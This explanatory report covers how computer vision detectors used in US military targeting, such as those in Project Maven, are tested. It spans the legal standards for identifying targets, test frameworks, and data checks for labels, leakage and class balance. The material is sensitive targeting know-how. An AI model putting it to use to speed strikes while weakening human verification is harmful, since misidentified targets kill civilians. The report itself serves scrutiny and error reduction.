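# Testing computer vision models for military targeting: data, models, systems and human-machine teams

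## How vision models are used in targeting and where testing comes in

A computer vision model is a program that has learned from labelled pictures to find things in new ones. Armed forces run such models on drone video and satellite imagery to look for vehicles, weapons, buildings and people, and some of what the models mark is later attacked. They do this because drones and satellites record far more than analysts can watch. But a model that marks a farm truck as a missile launcher can start a chain of decisions that kills the driver. A military uses testing to find out how often such errors happen and whether the people and procedures around the model stop them. Most public documents on that testing come from the United States, whose Project Maven is the best-known military program that uses such models.

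The usual model for this work is a detector. For each object it finds in an image, it returns a box, a class label such as "tank" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

### From image to attack

Suppose a satellite photographs a tank parked at the edge of a wood. What happens next varies between headquarters, but the steps follow a broadly similar order.

The first limit on identifying an object is how much detail the sensor captures. Shadow, cloud, netting or a slanting view can hide the detail that distinguishes a tank from a tracked excavator. People who use the image later can't restore that detail and can only request another image.

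The detector then returns a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.83". This score can be read as an 83 per cent chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 83 of every 100 detections with that score are correct. The detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a detection where the named target is absent, as when the detector marks the excavator as a tank. A false negative is a target that is present but gets no box. Whoever configures the system sets a threshold score below which detections are not shown, and raising it tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives. An analyst can recheck a false positive because its box is on the screen, but can find a false negative only by searching the unmarked parts of the image.

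An analyst then reviews the model's detections. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes this step in one American headquarters, where algorithms search optical and radar satellite images for targets including missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships. The detections appear in real time as a map layer in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, where the whole staff can see them, including the artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts. Presumably, many people can therefore see a wrong detection before any analyst has examined it. The analyst can compare earlier images of the same place, look for other evidence such as intercepted radio traffic, or accept the detection without checking it. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence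 Agency, which produces US imagery intelligence, finds little doctrine for handling confidence scores or uncertainty in operations. How much weight to give a score of 0.83 is therefore largely decided locally.

In nomination, someone on the staff enters the detected object as a candidate target, with coordinates, a description and a reason for attacking it. Errors unrelated to vision can arise here, such as a mistyped coordinate, an out-of-date record of the building next door, or the old position of a tank that has since moved.

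A legal adviser and a commander with the authority to approve the attack then review the file. Rules of engagement require positive identification, which means judging that the object is a lawful target. A correct class label is not enough for that judgement. These reviewers can catch what the analyst missed, for example by checking the location against a list of protected sites. But they work mostly from what the file contains, and if every item in it traces back to the same detection, several people may approve the attack on the evidence of one image. They may also have little time. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) relays a claim from a company conference that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people divided the review of these between them, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The claim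 is about capacity, and does not show that any staff has worked at that pace.

The last step is the hand-off to a weapon, which can also be done digitally. MeriTalk (2024) reports that General John Cogbill described an exercise in which his corps ingested data, used machine learning to find potential targets and passed them electronically to a shooter. A strike can follow within minutes. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, said in an interview with Democracy Now! (*The AI War on Iran*, 2026) that in 2022 the United States told Ukrainian forces about what it took to be a Russian mobile missile launcher, and they hit it 18 minutes later. Pictures taken after a strike may reveal an error too late to help anyone it killed, but they can still be used in the next round of training and testing.

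### Detection, recognition and identification

Labelling an object "vehicle", "tank" or "enemy tank" requires different evidence in each case. Engineers who design military sensors have separated the first two since the 1950s using the Johnson criteria, which state how much detail an observer needs for each task. Detail is counted in cycles (pairs of one light and one dark line) across the target's smallest dimension. Leachtenauer gives a version of the criteria from the US Army's night-vision laboratory. The last column below applies it to a tank 2.4 metres high, seen from the side, assuming that one cycle takes at least two pixels.

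| Task | What the observer can state | Cycles across the height | Largest usable pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | It is a military vehicle | 1.0 | 1.2 m |
| Recognition | It is a tank, not a truck or a personnel carrier | 4.0 | 0.30 m |
| Identification | It is a T-72 | 6.4 | 0.19 m |

In the coarsest picture the tank is only two pixels high. With 30-centimetre pixels it is eight pixels high, and an observer may make out a turret and a gun. With 19-centimetre pixels it is about thirteen pixels high, and the features that distinguish one model of tank from another begin to show. Even then the observer succeeds only half the time, which is the level of performance the criteria describe. For 90 per cent success, Leachtenauer gives multipliers from 1.75 to 3.56, depending on the exponent in the formula, so identification would require pixels of roughly 5 to 11 centimetres.

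These thresholds apply to people looking at pictures. The Army later replaced the criteria with a mathematical model that predicts the range at which an observer with a given sensor can detect, recognise or identify a target. Bijl (2011) treats such predictions as something to compare with a measured sensor test, since both are meant to forecast performance in the field. A detector has nothing built in to stop it from labelling an object more specifically than the image supports. If "T-72" is one of its classes, it can give that label to a smudge, and the score may or may not be low.

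The labels also form a hierarchy from general to specific. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets*, a paper on US Army definitions, puts a level called classification between detection and recognition and illustrates the hierarchy with the chain "a T72 is a Tank is a Tracked Vehicle". A correct "T-72" label implies that "tank" is also correct, but not the reverse. A test that accepts "vehicle" as a correct answer therefore does not measure how often the model would confuse a tank with an excavator.

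Early in Maven, Microsoft, one of the suppliers, found the finer classes too hard and cut one model down to two, people and vehicles, Manson told Democracy Now! Practised drone screeners could tell a weapon on a shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the difference was sometimes only three pixels. The military had wanted a model that told men, women and children apart, and a two-class model can score well in a test without doing that. Manson adds that this early case does not represent today's algorithms, but fine labels are still in demand. Pierson writes that for analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting requires telling a T-72 from the later T-90, and that the labelled images for this are hard to obtain and become outdated as opponents modify their equipment.

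Whether a tank belongs to the enemy is a separate question from what type it is. Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72, so even a perfect image of one may not show whose it is. Someone has to determine that from markings, position, direction of travel and other intelligence, which are not necessarily inside the detector's bounding box. The tank may also be a wreck or have been recently captured. Even if a detector made no errors on the class "tank", someone else would still have to answer these questions.

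### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, launched Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could review it. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) quotes Lieutenant General John Shanahan describing the aim as "finding the juicy parts where there's activity and then labeling the data". Teams of three analysts did that work at the time. The model was meant to make the first pass so that analysts could spend more of their time confirming what it had marked. Maven did little beyond detection at this stage, so evaluating the detector was nearly the same as evaluating the whole system.

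That stopped being true as the program grew. Google, an early partner, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. The data company Palantir then built the interface, the Maven Smart System, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others supplied models. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces how the XVIII Airborne Corps helped develop the platform and worked it into its targeting process. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the project among several of its bodies (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). A 2024 contract worth up to $480 million was to bring the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, the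 Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a stable budget line. He also moved its oversight from the geospatial agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (Reuters, in Newsmax, 2026, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*).

Counts of Maven Smart System users differ. Manson cited more than 25,000 accounts in the spring of 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who put the number at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. Neither Manson nor the official explained how users were counted, but nobody disputes that the number is growing.

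Most of the platform all these people use is now something other than vision models. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Vision models supply some of what appears on the map. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and Tom's Hardware adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A separate tool proposes which weapon to assign to which target. The platform also handles text using Claude, a language model from Anthropic, according to Newsmax. Officials put the volume at about 6 million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Marines file their situation reports in the platform. It is also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to remarks by the head of the AI office reported in Edwards (2026),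 *Cameron Stanley*.

This breadth makes it hard to use claims about Maven as evidence about detectors. Officials credit the system with helping American forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure does not show how many of the targets a vision model found first, how many came from older target lists, or how many matched their description in the target file. Similarly, a mistaken strike that passed through Maven could result from a false positive, a stale database record, a faulty text summary or a coordinate that someone entered by hand, and an investigator can tell these apart only with a log of each step.

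### Four kinds of test, and two purposes

American acquisition practice distinguishes tests by purpose. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that, in the Air Force, developmental tests help engineers find faults while they are still building a system and check whether it meets its technical specifications and the contract. These tests cover components and subsystems as well as the whole system. An operational test has typical users operate the system on realistic missions against a realistic adversary. A detector can pass a developmental test and fail an operational one if the images in the specification were clearer than those that reach a headquarters at night.

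In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) published frameworks that divide AI testing into four parts (CDAO, 2024). The middle column below condenses the definitions in a later CDAO briefing, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, and the questions in the last column apply them to the tank at the edge of the wood.

| Kind of test | What testers evaluate | A question it could answer |
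|---|---|---|
| AI model | The model and its data, on measures that suit the system and mission | How many tanks does the detector miss, and how many of its boxes are wrong? |
| Systems integration | Reliability, compatibility and security of the model inside a system | Does the box reach the map at the right coordinates, with its score, before the tank moves? |
| Human systems integration | Whether the system helps people to understand a situation, decide and carry out their mission | Do analysts reject the excavator and keep the tank? |
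| Operational | Representative missions, in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries | Does the staff nominate the right vehicles while the opponent hides some and plants decoys? |

Testing of human-machine teams need not wait until the data, model and system tests are finished. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers, recommends examining human-machine teaming and calibrated trust during development, because problems discovered late lead to costly rework. If analysts accept almost every box the model draws, finding this out during development lets engineers change the display at less cost.

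The four frameworks are non-binding guidance, so a program office can test only the model and then field it without breaching them. Any duty to test must come from other rules.

Retraining complicates the scheme further. When field conditions change, developers usually retrain the model on new data. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) points out that this creates a new version, which testers must evaluate again before it returns to use. An operational test of last year's detector is therefore weaker evidence about this year's, even if the user interface hasn't changed.

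Testers also have better tools for some kinds of test than for others. CDAO's shared software library for its testers covers only the first kind, starting with image classification and object detection. The office chose this focus because such tools work across many missions and require less knowledge of any one of them. It lists the lack of tools for testing in operationally realistic conditions as one of the main problems.

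## What the law requires of an identification

The law of war requires the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks to judge whether a person or object is a lawful target, whatever software they use. Lawyers largely agree on the rules for that judgement but disagree on how much doubt a commander may act on, so anyone who sets a pass mark for a detector has no agreed legal threshold to base it on.

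### Distinction, doubt and verification

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules. Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, who lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 prohibits attacks on civilian objects, which are all objects that are not military objectives.

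An object must meet two conditions to count as a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A house may meet it because fighters store weapons there now (use) or intend to (purpose). Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, say the second condition is often neglected. They give the example of a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross, when it is unclear whether destroying it would hamper the enemy at all. Correctly detecting the bridge does not help resolve that uncertainty.

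Article 50(1) requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether a house, school, place of worship or other object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. A detector applies no such presumption. If it scores "barracks" at 0.41 and "school" at 0.39, and its threshold is below 0.41, it will typically display "barracks" even though the image leaves a great deal of doubt.

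Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, according to a treaty definition quoted in Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*. If a drone could take a second look at a parked vehicle before a strike planned for the next morning, staff who skipped that check would struggle to show that they had done everything feasible. But a crew under fire from the same vehicle may be unable to take a second look.

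### States outside the treaty

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol. The rule of distinction still binds them as customary law, which is the set of rules that states follow in practice and regard as binding. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the United States generally accepts the Protocol's targeting provisions as customary law.

The rules on doubt have been the main exception. The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status for persons or objects, according to a post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of legal commentaries. Another post in the series quotes the Pentagon's concern that such a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians, presumably because fighters would gain more by posing as them.

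The Pentagon changed its position in July 2023 with an update to its Law of War Manual, the third according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The update also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. When it announced the update, the Pentagon affirmed that the law still allows personnel to act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

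It is unclear how much this changed. In a post for the Lieber Institute, Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former Army intelligence officer, calls the presumption "arguably unremarkable" because he expects responsible commanders already worked this way. The law on objects is also less settled than the new wording suggests. Lawfare cites a deskbook from the Army's legal school, according to which American commanders have no legal duty to presume an object is civilian.

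The 2023 text appears to be the latest version of the Manual, but the Pentagon has since revised its doctrine on choosing targets. It approved the new edition, which is unclassified, in April 2026 but didn't release it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV and based on Bloomberg's review of the document, describes new material on civilian harm and a chapter on potential systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. The newest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check whether the current one sets any standard for identifications made by a model.

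### Positive identification and reasonable certainty

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when it may use force. They can be stricter than the law. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) explains that these rules may put certain targets off limits for political reasons, such as influencing world opinion or limiting escalation.

Positive identification comes from these orders. American forces adopted it for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq to put the rule of distinction into practice. Pilots in the 1991 Gulf War were already under a similar instruction not to release weapons at targets they could not positively identify. The Joint Staff later defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that an object of attack, defined by its function and its location, is a legitimate target under the law of war and the rules of engagement.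 A detection such as "building, 0.91" gives the object's location but little information about its function.

The difficulty with this definition is deciding what counts as "reasonable certainty". Israel used the same words to describe its conduct in the 2014 Gaza conflict, adding that the certainty had to rest on reliable intelligence. Neither military specified a percentage. Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, quoted in Just Security, thinks the phrase is misleading because "certainty" makes a flexible standard sound fixed. In his view, reasonableness may come close to certainty at a high headquarters with ample intelligence and time, but it requires much less of a soldier who must decide at once with little information.

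"Near certainty", a stricter standard from American counterterrorism policy, has no numerical threshold either. President Obama's policy for strikes outside active war zones required near certainty that the approved individual was present and that no civilians would be injured or killed. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered the standard for the individual's presence to reasonable certainty but kept near certainty for avoiding civilian casualties. As Just Security points out, being sure that a particular man is in a building is different from being sure that he is a lawful target. A face-matching model might help identify the man, but it would not help determine whether he is a lawful target.

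When diplomats drafted the Protocol in the 1970s, Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that the presumption in cases of doubt should last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. Australia proposed that it should last until someone had established the person's status. The conference rejected both proposals and, as Schmitt and Schauss recount, left the required level of certainty open.

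States and experts have since described the required certainty in different ways. The British military manual presumes that a person is a civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt". A group of experts on air and missile warfare set the threshold at the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the main guardian of this body of law, refers to the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. The Pentagon's 2023 manual requires an honest and genuine belief and states that the law demands no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". Nobody defends an attack based on mere speculation, but the certainty required above that minimum varies with the circumstances.

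### What imagery can and cannot establish

Imagery can show an object's shape and position and, across several frames, its movement. It often does not show the facts that make a target lawful, such as whose side a person is on, what a building is being used for today, or whether someone is taking a direct part in the fighting.

A good drone video of a pickup truck on a road near the front can show the truck's type, speed and direction. A machine gun bolted to the bed would be strong evidence of military use, but without it, most of what the video shows is equally true of a farmer's truck. A rifle in the cab does not prove military use, because people in lawless areas carry weapons for their own protection. Schmitt and Schauss raise this possibility for an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp, and a similar one for a person digging beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb.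 Blank and Guiora write in *Updating the Commander’s Toolbox* that determining who is a lawful target becomes "nearly impossible" when fighters blend into the population.

Even knowing exactly who is in the truck may not settle whether those people can lawfully be targeted, because lawyers disagree about the rule for members of armed groups. Suppose the driver belongs to an armed group but only cooks for it. Schmitt and Schauss, like the Pentagon, hold that commanders may target any member of such a group. The Red Cross would protect the cook as a civilian unless he was directly participating in hostilities, because his continuous function does not involve combat. The same correctly labelled image would therefore support opposite decisions, depending on which view commanders follow.

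A barracks is military by its nature, but sharing a wall with one does not change a school's status. A playground in a satellite image is good evidence that children use the building, but the image can't show whether soldiers have moved weapons into the cellar. The opposite mistake can happen when a target file still describes a building as part of the barracks after it has become a school, as reports suggest happened before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran (Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos*). Article 52 refers to the circumstances at the time of the attack, whereas the ground truth in a test set dates from the day someone took or labelled the image. A detector can therefore match its label and still be wrong about the building on the day of a strike.

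A soldier who surrenders is still correctly labelled "soldier", but he is no longer a lawful target. Article 41 of the Protocol protects him once he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The much older ban on refusing quarter binds the United States through the 1907 Hague Convention, as Alaska Native News' *‘No Quarter’ Declaration by Pete Hegseth ‘Constitutes a War Crime’* notes. Raised hands may be visible in close drone video but are very unlikely to show up in a satellite photograph. A detector whose only relevant class is "soldier" or "person" could give him the same label and much the same score before and after he surrenders.

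Developers could train a model to recognise raised hands or a mounted gun, and testers could check its answers against the images. To test for affiliation or an object's current use, they would first need ground truth from another source, such as captured records or someone who has been inside the building. If an analyst labels a truck "enemy" from the picture alone, the label is an opinion, and a high score against such labels shows only that the model reproduces analysts' opinions.

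### False positives and false negatives

If a detector marks a farm truck as a missile launcher and a commander attacks it, the attack hits a civilian object and may kill the driver, which is the outcome Articles 51 and 52 are meant to prevent. If the detector instead misses a real launcher, nobody has broken those rules, because the law permits attacks on military objectives but doesn't require them. But the launcher may then fire at a field hospital or an apartment block and kill more people than the mistaken attack would have.

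Whether a mistaken attack violates the law depends on what the attackers knew at the time and on whether they did what was feasible to check the target. According to Corn, the Manual's "good faith" wording leaves unclear the legal position of a commander who honestly believes that a target is military when no reasonable commander would have agreed.

The danger of sparing a real target also has some legal weight. On ratifying the Protocol, the United Kingdom and France declared that the presumption of civilian status does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. A unit that believes a launcher is aimed at it may therefore act on less information than staff planning strikes a week ahead.

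For some classes, a false negative is the more serious error in law. Article 57 requires planners to minimise incidental harm to civilians and to call off an attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a planner uses a detector to count the people around a target and it misses a family in a courtyard, the planner may approve an attack that the law forbids, whereas marking a bush as a person only makes the planner more cautious than necessary. On legal grounds alone, a military would want a high display threshold for "missile launcher" and a low one for "person" when "person" detections are used to protect bystanders. A single accuracy figure for all classes would not show this difference between them.

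### The dispute over numerical thresholds

A military could try to turn "reasonable certainty" into a required error rate, for instance by ruling that no more than 1 in 100 approved targets may be wrong. The best argument for doing so is that an unspecified standard is hard to enforce or test. Corn compares the presumption of civilian status with the presumption of innocence, which would mean almost nothing to a jury that did not know how much proof was needed to overcome it. He had earlier proposed four levels of required information, borrowed from the standards that American law uses for searches, arrests and trials. The first two columns below follow Schmitt and Schauss's summary, with a short explanation of each standard. The third covers what a detector could contribute.

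| Target | Corn's proposed standard | What a correct class label contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion (enough for police to stop someone briefly) | Much, though someone must still establish whose tank it is |
| Objects that normally serve civilians | Probable cause (enough for an arrest) | Little, because "house" does not reveal the use |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | Little, because "person" does not reveal the conduct |
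| Unconventional targets away from active hostilities | Clear and convincing evidence | Very little, because the case depends on other intelligence |

These standards are verbal, and putting numbers on them shows how much error they would allow. "More likely than not" means anything above 50 per cent, so a commander who attacked people at just over that level of certainty would be wrong almost half the time. Supporters of numbers can reasonably argue that somebody is already choosing how much error to accept, and that verbal standards hide this choice. The scale of modern campaigns strengthens their case. If commanders had been 99 per cent certain of each of the 13,000 targets that officials claimed for Operation Epic Fury, and that certainty had been accurate, about 130 would still have been mistakes.

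Opponents of a fixed threshold argue that no single number could suit every attack. Schmitt and Schauss argue that such a threshold fits neither how militaries choose targets nor the law's balance between military necessity and humanity. They use formulas to show how the factors in a targeting decision interact, but warn against treating the decision as a mechanical calculation.

A simple formula of a different kind, from decision theory, shows why the threshold moves. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *A* the cost of attacking a civilian by mistake and *S* the cost of sparing a lawful target by mistake. The expected cost of attacking is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and that of holding fire is *p* × *S*. Attacking therefore has the lower expected cost only if

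*p* > *A* / (*A* + *S*)

The commander needs 99 per cent certainty if a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, and 80 per cent if it is four times as bad. The circumstances the Manual lists as relevant, which include the risks to civilians and to friendly forces, in effect change *A* and *S*.

Many lawyers would also reject one result of the formula. If missing the target would be nine times as bad as killing a civilian, any probability above 10 per cent would justify the attack, even when the person is probably a civilian. Adil Haque, a law professor whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss summarise, rules this out by setting a minimum standard of evidence that applies whatever the stakes. Under his proposal, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and it must be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief.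 A detector's score of 0.95 for "launcher" from one blurred frame may strongly favour that label and still be too little evidence to justify believing it.

A detector's error rate in a test can't show how certain a commander should be about a particular target without some knowledge of the area. Suppose a detector finds every missile launcher but also marks 1 farm truck in 100 as one. In an area with 50 launchers and 100 trucks, it produces 50 correct detections and about one false one. In a farming district with one launcher and 5,000 trucks, it produces one correct detection and about 50 false ones. The error rate per truck is the same in both places, but a commander who sees a box on the screen should be nearly certain that it marks a launcher in the first and very doubtful in the second.

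Criminal courts also have to decide how certain an identification must be. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* describes a robbery case in the District of Columbia in which the only evidence was an eyewitness who rated their certainty at "seven or eight". The appeal court found this insufficient, relying partly on a 1971 study in which judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" above 70 to 80 per cent. Judges can therefore use a number to reject weak evidence, but those in the study disagreed on where the standard lay. About a third put it at 100 per cent, which hardly any real evidence could meet.

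The objections are convincing against setting a single number for the commander's whole judgement, but much weaker against setting a maximum error rate for the detector, measured on imagery from the kind of area where the military will use it. The law does not set such a limit, but a military could impose one as policy, just as rules of engagement are already stricter than the law. Lawyers reviewing a new weapon could also ask for its error rate. Commanders would still have to judge each target on all the evidence, but they would know how often similar detections had been right. Without that, it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably decide how much weight to give a score of 0.83.

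## Checking the training and test data

Before scoring a detector, testers check both the training set, from which the model learns, and the test set, which they hold back from training. If a fifth of the objects labeled "launcher" in the test set are fuel trucks, or if the detector was trained on the same launchers it is tested on, its measured error rate will be wrong however carefully testers calculate it.

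Much of the public guidance on these checks comes with DataEval, an open-source library that the CDAO funds. DataEval's *Acting on Results* calls the library's results "diagnostic outputs, not decisions". It sets no pass marks for a targeting program, so each program has to decide which results are bad enough to stop work.

### Source and rights

Checking sources is mostly paperwork. Each image needs a record of which sensor took it, when and where, who labelled it and what instructions they were given. Pierson writes that imagery for analytic production at the geospatial agency must meet standards of provenance, consistency and reliability. These standards make suitable training data harder to obtain than in commercial work, where developers can tolerate errors and fix them as they go.

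The rights to use the data and labels need a separate check. A licence that lets analysts view a commercial satellite image may not let a contractor train a model on it. If the supplier owns the labels, the military may be unable to hire another firm to retrain the model when an opponent changes its camouflage.

A program should stop if its supplier can't list the images in the training set, because without that list nobody can rule out that the model was trained on the test images. DataEval's *Data Leakage* recommends keeping a written record for each data set and each model so that anyone can compare the training and test images. Even a complete record does not show that the labels are right.

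### Label quality

Ground truth usually comes from people who draw boxes on images and name what is inside. To check their work, a program can give the same images to two annotators, who label them separately. The share of labels on which they agree is a poor measure when one class is rare, since two people who wrote "other" on everything would agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

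Here *pₒ* is the share of objects on which the annotators agree. *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used every label as often as before but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 vehicles:

| | Second annotator: launcher | Second annotator: other |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: launcher | 20 | 15 |
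| First annotator: other | 15 | 950 |

The two annotators agree on 970 vehicles, so *pₒ* is 0.97. Each labels 3.5 per cent of the vehicles as launchers, so *pₑ* is 0.035² + 0.965², or about 0.932. Kappa is therefore about 0.56. That is "moderate" agreement by a common rule of thumb, but the rule doesn't account for how serious an error would be. The raw counts are more worrying, because the annotators agree on only 20 of the 50 vehicles that at least one of them labelled as a launcher. A program should not score launcher detection against these labels until someone has resolved the other 30.

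Kappa does not detect errors that both annotators make. If the picture is too coarse to distinguish an excavator from a tank, both annotators may agree on "tank" and be wrong. Kappa also leaves out any object that neither annotator boxed. An experienced imagery analyst should review the disputed labels and a sample of the agreed ones, preferably with better evidence than the annotators had, such as a closer photograph or a report from the ground.

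Some objects will still be ambiguous after that review. It is better to label them "uncertain" and report the detector's results on them separately than to delete them. DataEval lists quietly excluding borderline cases as a form of sampling bias, and the score would then reflect performance on only the easy objects.

Software can help find wrong labels. A pre-trained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together. DataEval then flags images that lie closer to another class than to their own. It may suggest a replacement label, but according to its documentation, a person must review every case. The method works best on isolated mistakes. If an annotator labelled every excavator at a quarry as a tank, the mislabelled images would lie close together and the method could miss them. The method can also flag a correct label,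 because a real excavator that resembles a tank may lie among the tanks.

### Duplicates and outliers

Satellites photograph the same airfields repeatedly, and a drone circling a truck records many almost identical frames. Software finds exact copies by comparing a short code, called a hash, computed from each image. To find near copies, it uses a perceptual hash. OpenTeams' *dataeval Cleaning Tutorial* explains that this method shrinks the image, removes the colour and records the coarse structure that remains, so the code usually stays the same after compression or a small change in brightness.

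According to the tutorial, the method also tends to fail on heavy cropping, rotation and mirror images. Rotation matters in overhead imagery because the same car park can appear at a different angle on each pass. DataEval's guide describes variants of the hash for rotated and flipped images, but these appear to handle only quarter turns and mirror images, so they might still miss a picture turned by 20 degrees.

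Duplicates within the training set mainly give some scenes too much weight, and a team can remove them and continue. Identical images with different labels are more serious because at least one label must be wrong. Copies in both the training and test sets invalidate the score on those images.

The outlier check flags images with unusual brightness, contrast, blur or size. The OpenTeams tutorial's outline tells users to remove statistical outliers. A team that did this automatically to a mostly daytime collection could delete its night images and then report a good score on a test set that has no night images. *Acting on Results* more carefully advises keeping a dark image if it is a genuine operational image and removing it if the sensor was faulty. If the outliers all come from one flight, the team has to find out whether the equipment failed or the flight met conditions missing from the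 rest of the collection. The outlier check would not find a mislabelled image of normal quality, such as a sharp, well-lit photograph of a plywood decoy labelled "tank".

### Leakage between training and test sets

Leakage occurs when a model benefits during testing from information it will not have in use, which makes its score too high. DataEval cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found 329 papers, across 17 scientific fields, whose results did not hold up once someone corrected for leakage. Dividing the frames of drone videos at random between the training and test sets can easily cause it.

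Suppose testers score a detector on 200 frames, each showing one vehicle. Of these, 160 come from videos that also supplied training frames, and 40 come from new sites. The detector labels 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly at familiar sites, partly because it has learned to label the object beside a particular barn as a truck. It labels 60 per cent correctly at new sites.

| Origin of the test frames | Frames | Correct labels |
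|---|---|---|
| Videos that also supplied training frames | 160 | 152 |
| New sites | 40 | 24 |
| All | 200 | 176 |

The team reports 88 per cent, but a commander who sends the drone to a new village gets 60 per cent. If all 200 frames had come from familiar videos, the team would have reported 95 per cent and had no result showing that the model does worse in new places.

To keep the training and test sets separate, a program should assign whole videos and sites to one set or the other before anyone extracts frames. Testers then count the video and site identifiers that appear in both sets. If the count isn't zero, they should discard the score, divide the data again and retrain the model. The count misses overlaps that the records don't show, such as the same truck filmed at two bases. Whether the sets can share a site depends on what the program wants to claim. A model that will be used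 at only one airfield can fairly be tested there, provided the test images are from later dates than the training images.

Images can also contain clues that won't be there when the model is deployed. Some recorded drone video includes the operator's display, with its crosshairs and range readings. DataEval points out that these tend to appear when an operator has already found a target, so a model can learn to look for the crosshairs instead of the target. A team can test for this by covering the overlay and checking whether the model's score falls.

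Even if developers never see a test set, they adapt the model slightly to it each time they use a score to choose the next version. No analysis of the images can detect this, so a program has to limit the number of runs and replace the test set from time to time. An old test set may also have been easier than the conditions it represents. When researchers used the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. DataEval reports this result but gives no comparable figure for overhead imagery.

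### Class balance and look-alike objects

To check class balance, software counts the boxes and images for each class. A collection might contain 50,000 trucks and 40 launchers, and a model trained on it could do well overall while missing most launchers. One remedy in DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* is to show the model images of rare classes more often, using the weight

*w* = max(1, √(*α* / *f*))

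where *f* is the frequency of the class and *α* is a setting that the team chooses. With *α* at 0.01 and launchers at 1 in 10,000, the weight is 10. But this shows the model the same launchers ten times as often and adds no new ones. A team should therefore count distinct vehicles as well as pictures, and stop if its 40 pictures turn out to show two launchers.

Having equal numbers of each class can help in training but give misleading results in testing. If a test set contained as many launchers as trucks, the measured precision (the share of detections that are correct) would be far higher than the model would achieve in a farming district where trucks vastly outnumber launchers.

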